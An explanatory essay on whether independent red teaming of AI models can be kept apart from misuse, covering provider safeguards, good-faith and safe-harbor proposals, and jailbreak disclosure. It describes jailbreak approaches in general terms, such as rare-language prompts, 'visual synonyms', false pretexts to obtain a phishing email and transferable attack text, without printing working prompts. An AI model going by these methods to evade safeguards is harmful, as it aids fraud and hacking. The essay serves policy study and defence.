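# Can independent red teaming of generative AI be kept separate from malicious use?

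## What independent red teaming is and why it resembles misuse

Independent red teaming of generative AI is the adversarial testing of a released AI system by people who do not work for the company behind it. The testers try to get a chatbot, an image generator or a coding agent to do things its rules forbid, such as writing malware, to find out how well the rules hold. Some have the company's permission, but many do not. The term comes from computer security, where a red team is a group authorized to imitate an attacker. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI researchers use the term more broadly, to cover the search for many kinds of flaws, with or without the owner's consent.

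People who want to misuse a model, meaning to cause harm with it through fraud, break-ins, abusive images or weapons work, often start as testers do, by trying to get past the model's rules. A company that shuts them out may therefore shut out testers too, and a trick that a tester discovers will also work for a criminal who hears of it.

### How a provider restricts a model

A model's provider, the company that develops or serves it, sets out permitted and forbidden uses in a usage policy. Breaking that policy also breaks the terms of service, so the provider can close the user's account or sue. But providers stop misuse mainly through safeguards, the technical and human measures that keep a model from giving harmful help.

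Providers first train a model to decline harmful requests, using grades that human raters, or an AI system standing in for them, give to its answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's models, describes these trained refusals as the first line of defense but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests in which OpenAI tried to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks. The new Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals.

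Providers therefore add filters, usually classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what the user sends and what the model produces, and flag or block whatever looks dangerous. These filters are now standard for the most capable models, and they are deliberately overcautious. In a 2026 post, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explained that it sorts hacking-related requests to Claude Fable 5 into four classes, ranging from ransomware and similar uses to routine defensive work. It sets the threshold for blocking so that some harmless requests are blocked too, and calls this over-blocking the "safety margin". A blocked request is thus weak evidence against the person who sent it, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

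Monitoring continues after the model has answered. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company scans the traffic developers send to its Gemini models and may have staff review projects with repeated suspicious activity. It stores prompts, surrounding context and outputs for 55 days for this purpose. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it rates as higher risk. Anthropic may penalise users with warnings, slower access, suspensions or bans. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "defence-in-depth" for stacking such layers so that one failure should not be enough to allow harm.

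Much of this assumes that the model runs on machines the provider controls. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker can't patch or monitor every copy. That is one reason so much outside testing up to 2024 used Meta's Llama models. Longpre and colleagues point out that a tester who runs Llama at home doesn't risk losing an account.

### What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some rely on unusual wording or a language that the provider's training covered poorly. Others rely on a false account of who is asking or why.

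The harm a jailbreak can do depends on its uplift, meaning what a person can do with the model's help that they couldn't do without it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If someone jailbreaks a current model into finding the same flaw, the severity is zero because every security scanner already detects it, even though the model's behavior is the same in both cases. A successful jailbreak therefore shows that a safeguard failed, but someone still has to assess how much harm that failure could cause.

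### In-house, invited and independent testers

Providers test their models with their own staff and with invited outsiders. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI works with the outsiders. The company decides which risks to look at first and which experts to invite, picks the model version they test, writes their instructions and usually prescribes a format for their findings. Some invited testers receive an early version without any safety measures, so they don't need to jailbreak it. Others attack the safeguards before launch. Testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, for instance, got around its defenses against sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", which describe something that looks similar without naming the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the defenses before releasing the system.

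OpenAI calls all this "external" red teaming, which is easy to confuse with independent red teaming. Longpre and colleagues use the second term only for outsiders who test systems already released to the public. These testers typically use the same product as everyone else and choose what to test. The provider cannot steer them, and Longpre and colleagues see this as much of their value, since a company that picks its own examiners has a conflict of interest. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that only the released product has the complete set of protections, including the detection and enforcement that a pre-release version may lack. Independent testers therefore face the same safeguards as a misuser would. This makes their results informative, but it also makes them hard for the provider to tell apart from other users trying to get around the rules.

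Most large providers forbid independent red teaming unless they have agreed to it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, lists "unsolicited safety testing" directly above "circumventing our safeguards" among banned uses. Anthropic bans jailbreaking "without prior authorization", though it runs a program where security researchers can submit jailbreaks that might unlock hacking help from Fable 5. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans bypassing safety filters but leaves room for exceptions on scientific or educational grounds. Cohere, a smaller provider, allowed adversarial attacks on its models if the attackers disclosed their findings appropriately, according to a 2024 summary by Longpre and several co-authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

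### What counts as good faith

If permission does not separate testing from misuse, the usual alternative is good faith, usually as defined by the US Department of Justice. In 2022 the department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The instruction does not affect civil suits or state law, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*.

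The definition has three conditions, and a researcher must meet all of them:

- **Purpose.** The researcher accesses a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw.
- **Manner.** The researcher works in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".
- **Use of the results.** What the researcher learns serves "primarily" to make that class of devices or services, or the people who use them, safer.

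Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owners does not meet the definition, whatever they call their work. Meeting it requires no degree, employer or license, because the definition covers only what people do and why.

The department's existing charging policy was written for security flaws, but much of what AI testers look for, such as a chatbot producing hate speech or encouraging self-harm, does not let an intruder into anyone's account. In April 2024 the security company HackerOne, which connects outside researchers with firms that want flaws found, asked the department to consider a separate charging policy for good-faith AI testing. HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) suggests that the company did not think the existing policy clearly covered such work.

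A month earlier, Longpre and colleagues had proposed a definition that closed this gap. They kept the department's wording but extended it from security flaws to any unwanted behavior that the provider's usage policy normally disallows. They call this work "safety research" and base two proposals on it: a legal safe harbor (a promise or law that protects good-faith testers who follow set rules from lawsuits and prosecution) and a technical one (a provider's promise not to suspend such testers' accounts, or to restore them on appeal). The idea has since been put into practice. HackerOne now offers its clients an "AI Research Safe Harbor", which covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, alongside its older safe harbor for security work.

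This extension is larger than it may seem, partly because the provider's own list of prohibitions now determines what a tester may try to elicit. OpenAI's list includes academic dishonesty, so checking whether a model will help a student cheat would count as safety research, as would checking whether it will help build a bomb. The condition about avoiding harm also has to work differently. A security researcher can often prove that a flaw exists without taking any data, but with a language model, the proof that a safeguard failed is frequently the forbidden text itself, which the tester has as soon as the test succeeds. Good faith then depends heavily on what the tester does next. One accepted practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the tester tells the provider first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed period, usually 90 days.

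### Two senders, one request

Suppose a tester and a criminal each open an ordinary account with the same provider. Each asks the model directly for a phishing email that poses as a bank to get the reader's password, and the model refuses. Both then paste in the same pretext, copied word for word from a public forum, and the model complies.

| | Tester | Criminal | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
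| Text sent | The request with the pretext | The same | All of it |
| Output | A usable phishing email | The same | All of it |
| Policy breach | Circumventing safeguards | The same | The breach |
| Purpose | To learn whether the safeguard holds | To steal passwords | Only what the sender claims |
| What the sender keeps | A record of the test, with the email as evidence | The email, ready for use | Nothing |
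| Whom the sender tells | The provider, and later perhaps the public | Nobody, or accomplices | A report, if one arrives |
| What the sender does with the email | Puts it in the report, or deletes it | Sends it to victims | Usually nothing, unless a victim or the police come forward |

At the moment of the request, a tester and a criminal look identical to the provider. They differ only in their intentions, what is on their own computers and what they do later. Asking them for their reasons would not help much, because the tester's cover story is as false as the criminal's. The test is meant to show whether the lie works. The model cannot check such a story from the text alone. In an assessment of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic found that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another of the company's models.

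Judging a single message is harder than judging a real account, which has payment details and a history. A criminal who requests two hundred variants addressed to customers of one bank leaves a trail, but a thorough tester may well request as many to measure how often the trick succeeds. The example also fits some harms better than others. An abusive image of a child is itself the harm, and a tester who generates one may have committed a crime regardless of their intent.

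Keeping testing separate from misuse therefore depends on whether anyone can distinguish testers from misusers, whether anyone can distinguish their conduct, and whether testers can keep their findings from misusers. Anthropic relies on distinguishing the people for hacking tasks that both professionals and criminals carry out, where in its view the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorization. It has Fable 5's classifiers block most such tasks until it can better limit them to "known good actors", and its vetted access programs allow people whose identity and purpose it has checked to work under fewer restrictions. Conduct might be distinguished by the pattern of an account's requests or, afterwards, by what the sender did with the results. Whether testers can keep their findings from misusers would remain a question even if every tester were honest and every provider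 knew it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a jailbreak that is not yet widely known can speed up misuse.

Views on these questions fall roughly into three groups. Longpre and colleagues argue that conduct separates testers from misusers, and that anyone who follows agreed rules should have protection. Others hold that research on jailbreaks helps misusers whatever the researcher's purpose. A third group wants testers to pass a check before they begin and to withhold what they find.

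## The view that conduct separates testers from misusers

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 whose expertise ran from red teaming to law, asked AI companies to stop punishing outsiders who test their models in good faith. Several of them published an open letter to the same effect. Their argument comes down to three premises:

1. Outside testers find flaws that the companies' own staff miss.
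2. A blanket ban on adversarial testing deters honest testers more than it deters misusers.
3. Protection can depend on how a tester behaved, with someone judging that afterwards, so misusers gain nothing from it.

If all three hold, a company that bans independent red teaming loses information about its own product and gains little safety. But some are better supported than others.

### What outsiders find

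Longpre and colleagues cite about twenty papers on weaknesses in generative models, most of them from 2023 and several by members of the group. One team got past GPT-4's refusals by writing in languages that are rare in training data. Others found that a customer could remove a model's safeguards by training it further through the provider's own service, without the provider noticing. The group argues that company safety teams may be too small and too uniform to anticipate everything a worldwide public will try.

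These papers show that outsiders found flaws, but they don't quite establish the premise, because a company may already have known of a weakness and kept quiet about it. Companies publish too little for anyone to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Most developers report safety evaluations of their main models, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them.

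That secrecy supports a more modest version of the premise. Without outside testing, the public mostly has to take the company's word for how well its safeguards work, whether or not its staff knew of a given flaw.

### Whom a ban deters

A researcher who loses an account for jailbreaking a model also loses it for every other project that uses it. In a talk titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that testers may worry about hurting their chances of a job at the company. A fraudster has neither concern. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes the companies' stance as an implicit threat to ban anyone who demonstrates a safety flaw.

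The threat can harm research even when it doesn't stop it. Drawing on conversations among themselves and with colleagues, Longpre et al. report that it pushes testers to study harmless prompts rather than dangerous ones, and text rather than images or models that use tools. Some testers share their results only with close contacts because they don't know what they may publish. When the group itself emailed OpenAI to ask which research the company's usage policy exempted, it got no answer.

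As evidence, the group compared seven developers' policies from early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None offered a full legal safe harbor for testing how a model behaves. Anthropic and Meta protected only research into conventional security flaws, such as unauthorized access to accounts, and both kept "final and sole discretion" over who counted as acting in good faith. OpenAI came closest because it had added "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor after reading a draft of the paper. Cohere tolerated attacks on its models but made no legal promise.

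Testers also had little idea what would happen if a company objected to their work. Only OpenAI and Anthropic described in any detail how they enforced their rules. Google and Inflection gave users some explanation when blocking a request. The group found an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney but not at the other four companies.

To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper describes one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its co-authors, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon ran to hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to keep suspended users from coming back.

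Anyone could check the policy comparison against the companies' published documents, but the suspensions are harder to assess. The group withheld the details of most of them to keep the researchers anonymous, so a reader can't count them or judge whether the accounts looked like misuse at the time. The group also calls its conversations an "imperfect sample", because they included only people who had chosen to do safety research and left out those the rules had scared off. That omission probably makes deterrence look smaller than it is, though talking to colleagues who share a grievance may make it look larger.

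This premise is also in some tension with the one before it. About twenty papers on model weaknesses came out while the bans were in force, and the group concedes that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The bans evidently did not stop people from publishing jailbreaks. They may still have steered testers away from the most dangerous subjects, but research that people were afraid to write up wouldn't appear in a list of published papers. The claim that bans deter honest people more than misusers is also only half supported, because the group collected no evidence on how misusers respond to a ban.

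A better-documented case comes from social media. *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), by Alex Abdo and colleagues at the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how two New York University researchers studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser plug-in that sent the researchers the advertisements Facebook showed them. In 2020 Facebook demanded that the researchers stop, since its terms forbade automated data collection. When they refused, it suspended their accounts, which also cut them off from Facebook's own research tools. The Institute represented the researchers in the dispute and so was not a neutral observer, but the events fit the premise well. Facebook could reach these researchers easily because they worked under their own names.

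### Protecting the project instead of the person

Longpre and colleagues took the idea of judging conduct afterwards from the same white paper. In it, the Knight First Amendment Institute drafted a US law under which anyone, with or without credentials, could collect certain data from a social media platform for a project meant to inform the public. The project would have to protect users' privacy and avoid seriously burdening the platform's systems.

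The draft law bases protection on the project rather than on who conducts it, because much useful research comes from people with no formal position and because "researcher" and "journalist" are hard to define. Letting a platform or the government decide who qualifies would also defeat the purpose of the protection.

Under this scheme, nobody needs permission in advance. If the platform sues, the researcher has to show a court that the project met the conditions. A project that began with good intentions and turned malicious loses its protection. The platform may still sue everyone else, and it may keep its technical barriers and build new ones. The Institute could therefore argue that bad actors would gain nothing, because they would face the same barriers and lawsuits as before.

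In 2018 the Institute had already asked Facebook to adopt a voluntary version, exempting public-interest research from its terms of service. After several months Facebook refused, saying it could not tell good-faith from bad-faith uses of the same tools. The Institute answered that the law makes such distinctions all the time, such as by letting medical researchers use sensitive health records. Both sides may have been right, because Facebook was worried about recognizing researchers while they were collecting data, whereas the Institute wanted a court to examine the project later, with much more information.

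### What each side would promise

Longpre and colleagues proposed a bargain between AI companies and testers based on this view. They wanted companies to offer it voluntarily, without a new law.

The company would promise not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who tests in good faith and follows its published rules. It would treat such testing as authorized and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If somebody else took the tester to court, the company would make known that the tester had acted in good faith. The group's most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. These promises would cover civil claims but not prosecution.

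The company would also make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize testers' accounts, since it could still suspend them after promising not to sue. It would explain suspensions, hear appeals and restore accounts closed by mistake. It could not restrict research merely because the results might embarrass it.

In return, testers would examine only systems the company had opened to testing. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for the usual 90 days, or longer if publication would break the law. They would not disrupt the service, destroy data or harm other users. A tester who came across someone else's private data would have to stop, report it at once and delete every copy.

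The group suggests two ways to decide whose accounts deserve protection. In one, universities and nonprofits would vouch for testers, as the University of Michigan did for researchers who wanted Meta's user data. Each organization would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to them. In the other, testers would register their plans with the company beforehand, giving their names, institutions, timetable and the forbidden topics they meant to explore. If the company's monitoring then flagged an account, staff could look for a matching plan and suspend the account if they found none. A registered tester who was suspended anyway could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within, say, 30 days.

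### Flaw reports and HackerOne's safe harbor

The 2024 proposal dealt mainly with one tester and one company. But a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on its competitors' models. A tester who tells only the first company leaves the others exposed. If the tester publishes after that company fixes its model, the others may learn of the flaw at the same time as the public.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report form, disclosure programs that accept more than security flaws, and better ways of passing reports to everyone affected. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, explains how these parts would fit together. On the form, a tester would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy that the output violated. Because a model may answer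 the same prompt differently each time, the tester should also state how often the bad output appears. A coordination center would send the report to the affected developers and hosting services, set a period of confidentiality before public disclosure, and handle requests to extend it.

Such a report would also give a company some evidence of conduct, since a criminal has little reason to disclose a working method to the company that can block it. The evidence is imperfect, because somebody could report a jailbreak and still use it for fraud until the company fixed it.

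In such a case, much depends on who has to prove what. Under the social media bill, the researcher would have to show that a project met the conditions. Longpre and Appel would reverse this for AI and say the company should refrain from legal action if there is no evidence that the tester broke the rules. Honest testers would then not have to prove that they never did anything harmful with an output, but the Monday fraudster would also be protected if nobody traced the fraud.

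On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) turned the legal half of these ideas into a standard text that its clients can adopt. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, had been one of the 34 authors.

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises to exempt good-faith AI research from any of its terms that would interfere, not to sue or report the tester, and to confirm the tester's good faith on request if someone else sues. The definition of good faith closely follows the Justice Department's but drops the word "solely", so a tester with a second motive, such as building a reputation, has less to worry about. HackerOne says some conduct may still fall outside the definition, such as withholding a finding until the company pays or copying a system to build a rival product.

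HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* also bars a company from deciding alone that a tester acted in bad faith and from withdrawing protection retroactively. These two rules bring the scheme close to what the academics had asked for. But adopting the statement does not change the scope of a company's program, so a company can display the badge and still prohibit testing of a given model. The statement also does not promise to keep accounts open or provide a right of appeal, so HackerOne offers only the legal one of the two safe harbors that the academics proposed in 2024.

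### What AI developers have adopted

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, February 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. HackerOne's scheme does not seem to have changed this much. HackerOne named no participating AI developers at launch, and its announcement mentions Anthropic only in a list of customers.

On May 7, 2026, Anthropic published a policy on HackerOne's platform for its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The policy does not mention the AI safe harbor. Anthropic had adopted HackerOne's standard text for security research in an older reporting program, now closed to new submissions (Anthropic, 2026), so the omission does not reflect a general objection to HackerOne's standard texts.

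Anthropic's own terms differ from the academics' proposal on nearly every point in dispute:

| | Proposal by Longpre and colleagues | AI safe harbor from HackerOne | Bug bounty policy of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Covered | Covered, on systems within the program's scope | Out of scope, though Anthropic invites reports by email |
| Lawsuits | None against testers who follow the rules | None against good-faith testers | None, if Anthropic is satisfied of the tester's good faith |
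| Judge of good faith | Not the company alone | Not the company alone | Anthropic |
| Account suspensions | Reasonable efforts to avoid them, and an appeal | No promise | No promise |
| When the tester may publish | Usually after 90 days | No period set | Once Anthropic confirms in writing |

The last row may matter most to an academic. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no date after which a tester may publish without its confirmation. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) likewise excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Under that policy, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately, a task that a coordination center would take over. Anthropic does pay for jailbreaks through another program, but testers have to apply and,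 under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, sign a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI seems to have moved in both directions. It widened its safe harbor in 2024, and in 2025 Wan and colleagues credited OpenAI, but not Anthropic, with disclosing enough about a bug bounty for AI flaws. But OpenAI's terms currently ban unsolicited testing, so a tester who hasn't been in touch with the company beforehand would be safe only if another part of the terms exempted them. OpenAI also runs its own network of outside red teamers. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, it selects them by application and commissions them as it sees fit.

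Even a company that discloses a great deal may not protect this kind of work. IBM scored 95 in the transparency index, the highest in its history, but its safe harbor covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability" (IBM, 2025). A tester who got an IBM model to write hate speech could not be sure that the safe harbor covered them.

### People whom later judgment does not reach

The weakest of the three premises is that misusers gain nothing when someone judges conduct afterwards. A fraudster may open an account under a false name, pay with a stolen card and live in a country whose police have other priorities. No court will ever examine what that person did with the model. A rule enforced later can deter only people who can be identified and fear the penalty, which describes honest researchers far better than professional criminals.

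Defenders of the safe harbor can reply that neither the usage policy nor the threat of a lawsuit deterred the fraudster before, so a company loses nothing by withdrawing that threat from people who report their findings and do no harm. This reply seems right as far as lawsuits go. It also explains why a ban can do more harm than good, since it frightens only the people whose reports the company would want.

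The reply works less well for suspensions. A provider can close an account without knowing the owner's name, and closing it works even if the owner never feared it. The fraudster then has to start again, which at Midjourney means using a new card and a new email address. If the provider hesitates because the account might belong to a tester, the fraudster can keep using it. The Knight First Amendment Institute could say that misusers would gain nothing from its bill because the bill left every technical barrier in place. Longpre and colleagues make the same claim for a proposal that asks providers to hold back one of those barriers, account suspension.

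"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" calls telling researchers from malicious actors the main challenge for a technical safe harbor, but considers it tractable and proposes registration as the solution. A fraudster who hasn't registered gets no extra time. But registration also makes the provider judge who the tester is, because staff reviewing a flagged account would check, among other things, whether it belongs to a "recognized academic or research institution". Southen, an artist working independently, would have needed an institution to vouch for the work. The Knight Institute had tied protection to projects precisely so that people without credentials would not be left out.

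A stricter reading of the conduct principle would let the provider suspend any account that looks dangerous and restore it once the tester has shown what the work was for. Misusers would gain almost nothing from this, because few would care to explain themselves to a reviewer. Testers, however, might wait a month for each decision, with their other projects on hold. That may be acceptable, but testers would not have the freedom from suspension that the 2024 proposal seems at first to offer. Longpre and colleagues write that the trade-offs "deserve more empirical analysis" and that others may weigh the risk of misuse differently.

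How much this matters depends on whether attackers already have the methods. On this view, criminals can learn enough from published jailbreaks and their own experiments that restricting testers protects nobody. Longpre and colleagues come closest to making this claim when they warn that bans discourage honest people from investigating the flaws that malicious actors exploit. They offer no data on which methods attackers use or where they get them. Their own rules also suggest some caution about the claim, since there would be little reason to keep a jailbreak confidential for 90 days if every attacker already had it.

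## The view that jailbreak research helps misusers whatever its purpose

Longpre and colleagues ask for 90 days of confidentiality, which reflects a worry that published jailbreaks could help misusers. Critics of open jailbreak research take this worry further. They argue that a model responds to the text it receives, whoever wrote it. If a tester posts a working jailbreak to push a provider into fixing it, a criminal who could never have found the wording can paste it in until the fix arrives, and the tester's good faith doesn't reduce the harm to victims.

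Publishing a jailbreak also spares misusers the time and skill needed to find it. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and some exploit weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix, so reporting one to a single provider may not prevent its misuse. And if honest testers get special protection, misusers have a reason to pose as testers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general form of this argument in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He sorts these hazards by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person can develop, or sometimes just from the news that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public,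 which shortens an adversary's search for a good way to do harm among countless options. So a tester who reposts an old jailbreak and says it still works may add to the risk, even though anyone could have found it.

Bostrom catalogues these risks without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain how to weigh the two. They ask whether attackers and defenders would have learned the same thing anyway, whether they can use it, and whether a fix exists and can spread. Publishing ordinary software flaws usually favors defenders, because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had applied this conclusion to their own field too readily. When criminals fake a chief executive's voice on the phone, for example, no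 software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases".

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" discusses what AI systems can do, such as generating fake news, and its argument applies only partly to jailbreaks. A provider can change a hosted model centrally, much as a company changes its website. Open-weight models are more like the locks in another of the paper's examples. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

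### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone who makes this argument wants jailbreak research to stop. Most do such research themselves and object to publishing the dangerous parts. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, sharply criticize the companies' secrecy. But they also write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that "a powerful jailbreak is not safe to disclose openly", because others could use it to extract dangerous information before the provider reacts.

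MLCommons, a consortium that builds standard tests for AI systems, takes the same position. Its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives scores and broad categories of attack but withholds the prompts, templates and code, partly because releasing them could "lower the cost of misuse". *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on 28 jailbreaks by a team at the AI provider Anthropic, also leaves out templates "to avoid enabling misuse".

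US officials acted on a related worry in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, and researchers at Amazon soon found a way past its safeguards. On June 12, after learning of this, the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone. It restored access on July 1. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive declined to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

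Sacks described the finder as a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic. The officials worried that the method might give untrusted people access to the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, a version of the model with fewer safeguards. The order restricted the model but not the people who had tested it.

### Four things a tester can release

"Publishing a jailbreak" can mean reporting that a model failed, releasing a program that makes it fail, or something in between. The case against publication is much stronger for some of these than for others.

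| What the tester releases | What a misuser still has to do | Who else has a use for it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a model fails | Find a method | Customers, regulators, the press |
| The general type of attack | Work out the wording and try variants | Other providers, researchers |
| Exact prompts | Paste them in before the provider blocks them | The provider, which needs to reproduce the failure |
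| An automated tool | Run it, and run it again after a block | Testers who compare many models |

A misuser learns little from being told only that a model failed. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so misusers can already expect some failures. A hospital choosing a chatbot, however, may need to know about the failure. Even so, Maple and colleagues publish each model's overall result but not which model failed on which type of harm. They withhold this detail mainly because they cannot yet give reliable margins of error, but they expect to keep withholding it for weapons of mass destruction in future releases.

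A general type of attack is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because it gives a skilled person somewhere to start. Exact prompts are closer to a data hazard, and using them takes almost no skill. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, makes the same distinction. It proposes that the US government rate jailbreaks partly by "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce them, and it ranks a published prompt above a published technique. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with a similar measure. A jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a tester who posts a jailbreak raises its severity on that scale.

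An automated tool can help misusers even more, because it can produce a new prompt when the provider blocks the old one. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that a release most benefits people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a method but not discover it. In their account, a research paper without code helps only fairly capable attackers, while easy tools widen the zone to include people with very little skill. The best attackers gain little from these tools because they could build their own.

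Defenders depend less on publication for the more dangerous items, because a tester can privately send a provider the exact prompt it needs to reproduce a failure. Withholding the material mainly hurts other researchers, who can't check a result without it. JailbreakBench, a widely used test collection, therefore requires contributors to submit their attacks openly. Maple and colleagues reply that developers can train a model to refuse the published prompts, which improves its score without making it safer against new ones. They let authorized reviewers see the withheld material instead.

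Withholding code may not prevent much misuse. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbreak Foundry* that AI agents can turn published attack papers into runnable programs that work about as well as the originals. A tester who wants to keep a tool out of circulation may therefore have to leave out details of the method too, which makes the paper less useful to everyone else.

Some researchers answer that one more jailbreak makes little difference. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025), which presents new jailbreaks, argues that misusers already have older ones, along with uncensored models and ways of retraining a model to drop its refusals. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that publishing a method does less harm if attackers would have found it by themselves. But they reject the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing or that a single paper adds little,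 because every author in a field can say so. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

An uncensored model is also a substitute only for tasks it can do. The 2025 paper relied partly on the judgment that language models alone were not yet capable enough to do extreme harm. That judgment is out of date, at least for hacking. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A criminal who wants that level of help from Fable 5, which is built on the same underlying model, has to get past its safeguards.

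### Jailbreaks that work on many models

A universal jailbreak works for many different requests, so one piece of text might unlock help with both hacking and weapons. A transferable jailbreak works on more than one model.

Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that attack text optimized by a program could carry over from one model to others. More recently, a coauthor of "AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken" combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. This supports the worry that published techniques can add up to something more dangerous than any of them alone. But the result for the other two models was evidently different, so providers can do something about this risk.

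MLCommons' benchmark is more detailed because it applies the same attacks to every model. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, then repeated the requests disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

The effect varied widely around this average. For the three smallest models, the share of unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points, while three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than before. Those three may have refused because they recognized the disguise, or they may not have understood the disguised request. Errors by the automated judge may also have contributed. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that eight models are too few to establish a pattern by size, but the result is evidence against the idea that a published jailbreak threatens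 every model equally. In this sample, known attacks increased unsafe answers most in the small models, which are often less able to give dangerous help.

### Flaws that outlast a fix

Critics also doubt that providers can fix the flaws that testers find. CNAS calls jailbreaks "fundamental to machine learning". A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and no set of examples covers every possible wording. Google has declined to run a disclosure program for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods let a provider block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

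For individual jailbreaks, the evidence favors Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Within about two and a half weeks of the government's order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When Zhu and colleagues tried their 28 jailbreaks on the classifier that guards Anthropic's models against biological misuse, most hardly ever got through. Many of the 28 had come from Anthropic's own bug bounty, so the company could already have learned from them. A single published jailbreak may be useful to a misuser for only a short time, at least on a model whose provider is paying attention.

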